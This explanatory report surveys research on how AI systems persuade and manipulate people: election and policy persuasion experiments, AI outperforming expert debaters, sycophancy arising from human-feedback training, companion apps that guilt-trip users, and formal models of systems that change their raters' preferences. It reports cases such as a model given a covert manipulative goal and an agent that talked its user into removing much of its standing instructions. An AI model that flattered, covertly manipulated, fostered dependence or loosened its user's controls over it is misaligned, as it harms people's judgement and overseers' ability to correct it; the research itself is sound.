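# Human control over AI systems that influence people's choices and loyalties

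## What does it mean for an AI system to direct people, and for people to control it?

An AI system directs people when its output changes what they believe, value, choose or join. People control an AI system when they can see what it is doing, change it and stop it. Often a person controls a system and is directed by it at the same time. For example, someone who types instructions to a chatbot may also be taking its advice on whether to leave a partner. AI systems now advise people, argue with them, keep them company and occasionally offer them work.

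Some people let a chatbot run their courtship. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In one group of conversations, users asked what to say next over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. They received complete romantic messages, with emojis and a time to send them, and appeared to send them with little or no change. A chatbot can also argue for a policy. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's model Gemini 3 Pro to favour one side of a policy question and keep that goal covert. Participants rated their view of the policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with the model for at least five turns, and rated their view again.

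Companion apps offer a simulated friend or partner. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of such apps, had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion replied that they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. The last case involves an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools, accounts or money. *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) reported that agents have posted job ads on Upwork, a freelancer marketplace, to hire people for tasks the agents could not finish. They had found few takers by March 2026. A freelancer who accepted such a job would have software as a client, much as the staff of an AI-run shop have software as a manager.

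### Kinds of influence

All four are cases of influence, which covers any effect a system has on what a person believes, values, chooses or joins. Calling something influence does not imply that it is wrong. Whether influence is acceptable depends largely on how it affects a person's judgement. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move their savings into a product called Plan A. The chatbot could push them towards it in at least five ways.

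| Kind of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Openly, with reasons and evidence the person can weigh | "Plan A charges 0.2% a year and your present plan charges 1.1%. Here are both price lists." |
| Manipulation | By getting around the person's capacity to reason, or by misleading it | "You have let your family down over money before. Will you do it again?" |
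| Deception | By deliberately causing a false belief | "Your present plan closes on Friday," when it does not |
| Coercion | By a threat that leaves only one acceptable option | "Move your savings or I will lock you out of your account." |
| Nudging | By arranging the options so that one is easier, while all stay open | "I have filled in the form for Plan A. The menu has the other plans." |

These kinds of influence overlap. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats rational persuasion and manipulation as two branches of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation therefore does not require falsehood. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who tries to keep someone off a plane by telling them about real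 recent crashes. Coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact, since the victim correctly concludes that only one option is bearable. One speaker often uses several kinds together. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Honest persuasion can still lead to a bad result, as when someone follows sensible advice to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that persuasion can respect a person's autonomy and still be wrong because of the harm it does. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to deliberate, from outcome harm, which occurs when a changed belief or action works against the person's interests. In their view, attempted manipulation does process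 harm even when it fails.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into influence that bypasses reason (often because it stays hidden), trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. The choice of definition matters for the companion that kept asking for reassurance. Its request was open and need not have contained a falsehood, so it counts as manipulation only if pressure can. The philosopher Robert Noggle has tried to unify trickery and pressure by arguing that both work by inducing a mistake. The tricked person takes on a faulty belief or emotion, and the pressured person acts against their own better judgement. On this account, a guilt trip would get around someone's reasoning even when done openly.

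Nudges are disputed too. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon gives a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a passenger on a packed train, who can't avoid bumping into people but may not use that as an excuse to bump a rival for a job out of the door. A chatbot also has to put something first in its reply, which excuses some framing but doesn't excuse choosing a frame for its effect on the reader.

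### Training on human ratings

A chatbot's training heavily affects which kinds of influence it uses. Developers first train a large language model on a vast amount of text, which, as Carroll and colleagues point out, includes novels and other writing full of manipulation for the model to imitate. Developers then refine the model with ratings from people, who mark which of several alternative replies they prefer. Because human raters are slow and expensive, developers use the ratings to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict how a person would rate a reply. The assistant produces replies, the preference model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards whatever scores well. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers now also use synthetic data generated from written principles of conduct, but human feedback still plays a central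 part, according to Sharma and colleagues.

A rating records what someone liked at the moment of reading. If raters favour replies that agree with them, the preference model scores agreement highly and the assistant drifts towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (quoted in Willison, 2026) reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic then added training data on relationship guidance, and its next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic in that area half as often as Opus 4.6. Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy, at least where they measure it.

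### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

A system can learn to manipulate people without anyone at the company wanting it to. Carroll and colleagues focus on such cases and ask whether the system had an incentive to influence the person, whether it acted with intent, whether the influence was covert, and whether it did harm.

An incentive exists when a behaviour would raise the system's reward in training. Researchers can draw this as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through facts about the world, to its reward. Take a system that recommends posts. At step *t* it shows the user a post *a*ₜ, the post alters the user's state *s*ₜ₊₁, and that state affects the next reward *r*ₜ₊₁:

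*a*ₜ → *s*ₜ₊₁ → *r*ₜ₊₁

If training rewards the sum of *r* over many steps, the system has an incentive to change the user now so that later rewards are easier to get. The diagram shows only which behaviour would increase the total reward. A weak or poorly trained system may never learn that behaviour, and a system with random settings could in principle produce manipulative output with no incentive to do so.

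Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their scheme, a person who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and one who knows but does not agree is being coerced. Guilt trips do not fit this scheme well, because people usually notice them but they threaten nothing as serious as coercion does. Harm is also hard to establish, because one has to estimate how the person would have changed without the system and then judge which changes are bad. A tutoring program that picks maths exercises, for example, has an incentive to change its pupils' beliefs, and people want it to do so.

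Intent is the hardest of the four to establish. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A formal version by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner requires, roughly, that the system took the action, had an alternative, and expected at least as much utility from the action as from any other. Checking the last condition requires access to the system's model of the world and its goals, and a language model stores neither in a form that people can simply read. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains a test by Ward and others based on the system's choices. Under this test, a system intended an outcome if it would have chosen differently had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. If a companion app would still plead with a user who was certain to stay, then by this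 test it does not plead in order to keep the user.

Such a test is hard to run on a real model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares several kinds of deceiver. A stick insect fools predators with its body and cannot do otherwise. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden, perhaps because it has learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is the likelier explanation. Researchers can likewise vary a model's prompt and see whether its behaviour changes with the listener's beliefs. But a model instructed to deceive may only be playing a role, and a prompt can change what the model treats as true, in which case an apparent lie is better described as an honest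 statement.

The policy experiment is ambiguous in this way because the researchers supplied the covert goal. Akbulut and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how often the model attempts manipulation (propensity) and how often its influence changes belief or behaviour (efficacy), neither of which requires deciding what the model intended.

### Dependence, attachment and loyalty

Repeated influence can leave a lasting tie. Dependence means finding it hard to function or decide without the system. Attachment is an emotional bond with it. Loyalty is a willingness to defend, promote or make sacrifices for a system or its persona. A driver who is lost without a navigation app depends on it but may feel nothing for it, while someone fond of an AI companion may manage well during an outage. *Generative Confidants* (2026) describes users who mourned companions after software upgrades, and mentions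 the complaints that followed OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5. Such complaints could come from dependence, attachment or loyalty, which are easy to confuse from outside.

Researchers use terms such as "emotional dependence" differently. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) applies it to any turn in which a user seeks comfort from the AI, which is a much weaker condition than being unable to cope without it. The study distinguishes this from emotional deference, in which the user lets the AI decide questions such as whether they are "overthinking" a worry about a relationship. Claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs appeared in five transcripts (6.9% of those studied), and compulsive return to the app appeared once. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reliance on the AI for daily emotional regulation, and finds it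 most visible when the AI is unavailable or loses its memory. Interruption is probably the better test of dependence, since comfort-seeking alone cannot show how a person would manage without the system.

In the trials of *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people also grew more attached to AI that sought a relationship, even as they found the conversations less appealing. Loyalty may have a separate source in the human tendency to give care. People normally turn to an attachment figure for safety, but *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companions also engage this tendency. The woman whose companion kept asking for reassurance was looking after it, and that kind of care is already a small sacrifice for a system.

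### Who can see, change and stop a system

Control over an AI system means being able to see what it is doing, change it and stop it. Oversight is the part of control in which people check the system's conduct and decide whether it may continue. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the relevant people want or would endorse. It is distinct from both control and oversight, since people could be unable to stop a well-aligned system or able to stop a badly aligned one.

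Users see the replies they receive. They can change their instructions or quit, but quitting ends the system's influence only on them. Developers, and the deployers who put a developer's model into a product, have much broader control. They can monitor a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning and, to some extent, internal activity, all of which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists as things to monitor. They can also retrain a model or withdraw it. States mostly act through companies, by demanding information, setting rules or ordering a halt.

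Formal authority over an AI system may be of little use on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people also need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. An organisation with the authority to shut a system down may still have no acceptable way to keep essential services running afterwards. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to monitor them and to disregard, override or reverse their output. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this requirement naive when applied to agents, because it assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that reversal is technically feasible.

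Records of past failures give some idea of who stops AI systems. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms and found that nothing halted the system in 972 of them, about 80%. In the other 241, companies and other private institutions stopped the system 76 times, government agencies 58, courts 41, and infrastructure providers such as cloud platforms 34. A cutoff inside the system stopped it only 32 times. The database contains only reported incidents, and a harm averted by a quick stop is less likely to be reported, so the 80% may well be too high. Perez's scheme has no category for users who stop using a system, which is reasonable because the system keeps running for everyone else.

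In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Perez writes that Anthropic trained a classifier to block the method and that access returned in stages until 1 July. The government could force a shutdown and Anthropic could alter the models to get access restored, but customers could do neither. Although the dispute concerned cybersecurity, people who relied on the models for advice or companionship also lost them abruptly.

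People who build their own companions hold many more of the controls. Participants in *A Life of Its Own* (2026) approved their agents' spending, read activity logs and screened new tools. Many of these controls were only advisory. One participant had an informal agreement that the agent would consult them first, which depended on the agent keeping to it. When corrections didn't last, the main control left was to use the companion less. Another participant could rewrite her agent's standing instructions, and she removed a large part of them at the agent's "strong suggestion".

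## How strongly can an AI system change what people believe and do?

One conversation with an AI system moves people's average view on a political question by about 1.5 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the question, the model and its instructions. In text chat, AI systems are now more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. But most of the change in views fades within months, and nearly all the evidence comes from people researchers paid to have the conversation.

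Most of the experiments use the same design. Participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as one in favour of live facial recognition by the police. The researchers then randomly assign them either to have a persuasive conversation or to do something else as a control group, and everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If the conversation group averages 58 and the control group 48, the effect is 10 percentage points. This difference could come from everyone changing their rating a little or from a few people changing theirs a lot, and it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

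### Voters in three elections

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of campaign advertising on votes at less than one percentage point. It reviews, among other work, experiments in which Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots campaign for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, two months before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to stay respectful, rely on facts and fit its arguments to each participant's stated preferences.

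In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The larger shift is roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Scientific American, David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, called the American result "not a huge effect". The results in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118) surprised him more, because chatbots there moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

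In all three countries, the chatbots did more to win over a candidate's opponents than to firm up supporters, perhaps because supporters had less room to move. It is less clear why Americans moved so little. The effect reached double digits in another experiment by Lin's team, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, so Americans can shift a long way in one conversation. Their views of Trump and Harris were probably more settled than their views of a drug law, though the experiments did not test that explanation.

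The team looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the chatbots' messages and found that supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of persuasion. Emotional appeals and direct calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. Science in Poland reported that the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the Canadian chatbots from citing facts and data. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country, despite the instruction to stick to facts.

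None of this relied on concealment. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of a model make it persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant.

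| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to supply information, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

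The reward model works like a preference model, but it predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored as most persuasive. This increased the opinion shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not stop others from using strongly persuasive AI.

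The small gain from personal information is surprising, since much public worry about AI persuasion concerns messages tailored to each voter. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But they found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the top row of the table. Length may explain the difference, because Hackenburg and colleagues compared a 200-word message with a chat averaging seven turns, and the chat had room for many more arguments.

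Telling models to use some techniques from psychology made them less persuasive than the basic instruction did. This happened with moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Vargiu and Nai report that the researchers estimated an average effect of 16 points when every feature that increased persuasion was combined, and 26 points among people who began by disagreeing. The same features made the models less accurate.

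### AI against expert human persuaders

The 2025 experiments could not show whether a skilled person would have done better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) addressed that question with four preregistered experiments. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers collected 18,978 conversations from 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers instructed all of them to supply information.

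All the human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies themselves, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research.

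| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The gap between the coached debaters and AI comes from the second experiment alone. Before coaching, the debaters trailed AI by 6.0 points on the equivalent measure, so coaching narrowed the gap by about a third.

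The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

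Because averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, the researchers estimated a separate effect for every persuader in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's effect. The most persuasive person, a coached debater, had an effect 4 points smaller than the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group.

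These results come from persuaders who were strangers to the participants. A friend or a family doctor might do better by text than any debater. Experienced salespeople and politicians did not take part. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, which may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers. Face-to-face conversation could also favour humans, though earlier research found that political messages are only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

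### The number of claims in a conversation

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write each reply, which ran to 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The AI therefore made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues proposed that this volume of information explains the AI's lead.

To test the idea, they limited some of the AI persuaders to human length and speed, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The number of claims fell to about 12, and the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the restricted AI lasted as many turns as those with the unrestricted one, so longer conversations do not explain the lead. Participants' ratings of their partner fit the same account. The restriction lowered ratings of the partner's arguments and of how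 much participants had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 or 7.

The researchers also compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, plotting each group's persuasive effect against the logarithm of its average number of claims. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups. After controlling for this, they found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Among the human persuaders, those who made more claims were also more persuasive.

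The experiment is good evidence that AI's advantage depends on how much it can write and how fast. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims matters, because the restriction changed length, speed and claims all at once, and the 89% comes from comparing only 13 averages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, but those experiments didn't vary the number of claims on its own either.

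It also matters why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular listener. Both would be compatible with rational persuasion. But people may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without examining any of them, in which case they would be persuaded without using their judgement. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

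Other results suggest that people did not examine the claims closely. Participants were almost no more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and were just as strongly associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. This is hard to call rational persuasion, since participants apparently could not tell good evidence from bad. Accuracy then depends mostly on whoever builds and instructs the model. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, which suggests that developers have real influence over accuracy.

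### Real money

People's opinions are easy to change when those opinions have no consequences. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed this time to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. The researchers changed the strategy because earlier work had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

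People who talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, compared with about 7 pence more for people who talked with a canvasser. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated gave more. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. People also part more easily with a pound they have just received than with their own savings, so the result does not show that AI could triple a charity's income.

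### Instructions to manipulate

The experiments so far asked models to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when a model is instructed to manipulate. Their policy experiment was part of a set of nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements.

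One group talked with Gemini 3 Pro after it was given a covert goal and told not to deceive or invent misinformation. For a second group, the model was also told to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A third group read cards with arguments for one side and did not use the AI. The table shows the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the side that the AI or the cards supported.

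| Topic | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI with a covert goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers report these results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of switching with the AI by the odds in the group that read cards. For the model with manipulative tactics, the ratio was 3.4 in finance, 2.1 in public policy and 1.4 in health. The cards were also a form of persuasion, so the ratios measure the AI's effect beyond that of one-sided reading and are not comparable with Hackenburg's percentage points.

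People's behaviour changed less than their beliefs. In finance, 62% of people who talked with the manipulative model staked part of a real bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In public policy, both versions of the AI led more people to agree to sign a petition, but neither had a statistically clear effect on donations. In the health studies, neither version had a clear effect on behaviour.

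The health results may be partly due to the materials, since the health cards looked like reviews from ordinary users and persuaded people better than the cards for other topics. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. A test in one area is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do in another. Tests in one country are also weak evidence for another, since results in India differed from those in Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons.

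In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was instructed to manipulate, against 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. Yet the two versions changed about the same number of minds on policy, so how often the model used these tactics was a poor guide to how well it persuaded people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on an out-group and doubts about other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt mainly with people who are already resisting it.

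The measure of propensity is imperfect because a second language model counted the tactics. It matched expert labels on about 95% of clear examples but human labels on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy studies. In health, the extra manipulation did win more people over, so the two measures are sometimes related. Still, training a model to stop using guilt trips may not make it less persuasive, and a safety test that counts only changed minds would miss most of the difference between these two versions of the model.

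### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same abilities can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence against their particular beliefs. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. In the main analyses of 2,044 believers, the conversation reduced belief in the theory by about 20%. It worked even on people with deeply entrenched beliefs and weakened participants' belief in other conspiracy theories.

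A 20% reduction would lower a belief rated 80 out of 100 to 64. Most participants still believed the theory afterwards, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in the article, thinks the needs that drew people to the theory remain. If so, the conversation weakens one belief without making people less drawn to similar ones. But participants' belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell, which is some evidence against his view.

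*Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern after the authors reported that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors found that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. They published corrected data in September 2026.

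Later experiments support this finding. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found the effect for one of the oldest groups of conspiracy theories. In *Just the facts* (2025), an experiment with 1,297 people, the effect persisted under most changes to how participants interacted with the model. The effect also does not depend on trust in machines. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found it even when people thought the AI was human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite people seeing them as AI.

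These findings are consistent with the idea that the information itself persuades people, whoever delivers it. But Hackenburg and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a conversation leaves someone better informed depends on which side the model argues for and whether its claims are true.

### How long the effects last

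In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. About a third of the effect in Lin's American experiment also lasted a month. The effect in the conspiracy research looked more durable. The original paper described it as having "persisted undiminished" for at least two months, as quoted by Nieman Lab, while the summary of the corrected data says only that it remained. Specific evidence against a specific belief may have a longer-lasting effect than a general case for a policy, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

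The longest follow-up comes from the contest with expert persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did so. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

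A small part of the effect remained after the session ended, which suggests that participants had not only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. The researchers also suspected that fast, dense messages leave people little time to think of objections. Psychologists have found that opinions formed with little scrutiny tend to fade faster, yet AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as human persuaders did.

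### Getting people to listen

Outside a study, nobody has to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Waldron reports that Rand calls getting people to engage a high bar. Few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's software, and those who did would also hear from friends, the news and the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that exposure may matter more than persuasive skill. The number of people who see a message varies far more than its power to persuade each of them, so a weak argument can have more influence than a strong one if many more people see it.

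People might also learn to discount arguments from machines. There is little sign of this so far, since labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. Researchers have separately tested the effect of disclosing an intention to persuade, which such a label does not reveal.

Some of these barriers are already lower. Political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A chatbot that someone consults daily already has their attention, and it can return to a subject before the effect of the last conversation has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a conversation's effect remained after months without deliberate repetition. They do not know whether regular conversations would only maintain the effect or increase it.

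## Why would an AI system steer people?

An AI system may steer people because its training rewarded influence, because its owner told it to, or because it needs someone's help to finish a task. A chatbot that flatters its users may have learned to flatter from their ratings. A chatbot that recommends its owner's products may be following instructions. An agent that cannot pay for something without its user's approval has a reason to seek that approval, whatever its training rewarded. These causes can combine, but they call for different remedies. An owner can rewrite an instruction in minutes, but behavior learned in training may persist even after safety training.

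### Ratings that change the rater

Suppose a chatbot gives one reply a day and its user rates each reply from 0 to 1. The user rates a candid reply 0.6 every day. A flattering reply gets 0.5 on the first day, but the flattery changes the user, who rates flattering replies 0.9 from the second day on.

| Reply | Day 1 | Each later day | Ten-day total | Total by the user's original standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
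| Candid | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 5.0 |

Training that maximises the ten-day total favours flattery, which scores 0.5 on the first day and 0.9 on each of the next nine, for a total of 8.6. By the standard the user held at the start, each flattering reply is worth 0.5, so the ten days come to 5.0 and the user has lost out. A system that maximises only the next rating chooses candour, which scores 0.6 to flattery's 0.5. Maximising over two days reverses the choice, since flattery then totals 1.4 and candour 1.2.

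The figures do not show that the change was bad. The user may have come to value encouragement for good reasons, in which case 8.6 is the fairer total. Asking the user won't settle this, because the influence in question has already shaped their answer.

### Reward functions that a system can alter

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned this problem into a formal model. Researchers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. The system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, arrives in a new state and receives a reward from a fixed function *R*. Carroll and colleagues added a variable *θ* for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges the system. Each *θ* has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the system's actions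 can change *θ* as well as *s*:

*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

This expression gives the probability of each next state and each next *θ*. Designers then have to decide which *θ* to judge by. If they add up rewards as the person gives them, they maximise the sum of *R*_θₜ, which is 8.6 for flattery in the ratings example. If they stick to the person's initial standard, they maximise the sum of *R*_θ₀, which is 5.0.

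In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He dislikes the first one and rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one +100. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so the system converts him. The original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, while the converted Bob would want it always to do so. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best by every standard the person could come to hold. The scores don't determine which Bob is right. The same scores could describe a system that gives a reluctant child piano lessons she comes to love, which most parents would welcome.

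Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment, each with a different answer to whose standard counts.

| Standard that counts | Choice in the ratings example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Flattery | Rewards changing people so that they give higher ratings |
| The person's at the end, looking back | Flattery | Ignores every earlier objection, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
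| The person's at the start | Candour | Can lock people into old preferences, or make them miserable in pursuit of them |
| The one the person would have developed without the system | Candour | Gives up on helping people develop better than they would have alone |
| The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how it develops | Candour | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
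| The person's at the next step only | Candour | Makes the system less capable and still permits some harmful influence |
| One that designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Someone has to choose, and the system may still move people away from it |
| Every standard the person could hold, all of which must favour the system over its absence | Depends on how each version of the user views having no chatbot | Often permits only inaction |

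Under the initial standard, a system can have a reason to prevent or reverse changes of mind, even though it ignores them and so seems to have no reason to cause them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers measure his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

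Current models can keep acting on a user's old preferences without any objective to do so. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on months of generated conversation in which users' preferences changed. The users mentioned the event that changed their minds but never stated the new preference. All 25 models picked the outdated preference more often than random error would explain. They had failed to notice the change rather than resisted it, but a user would get outdated advice either way.

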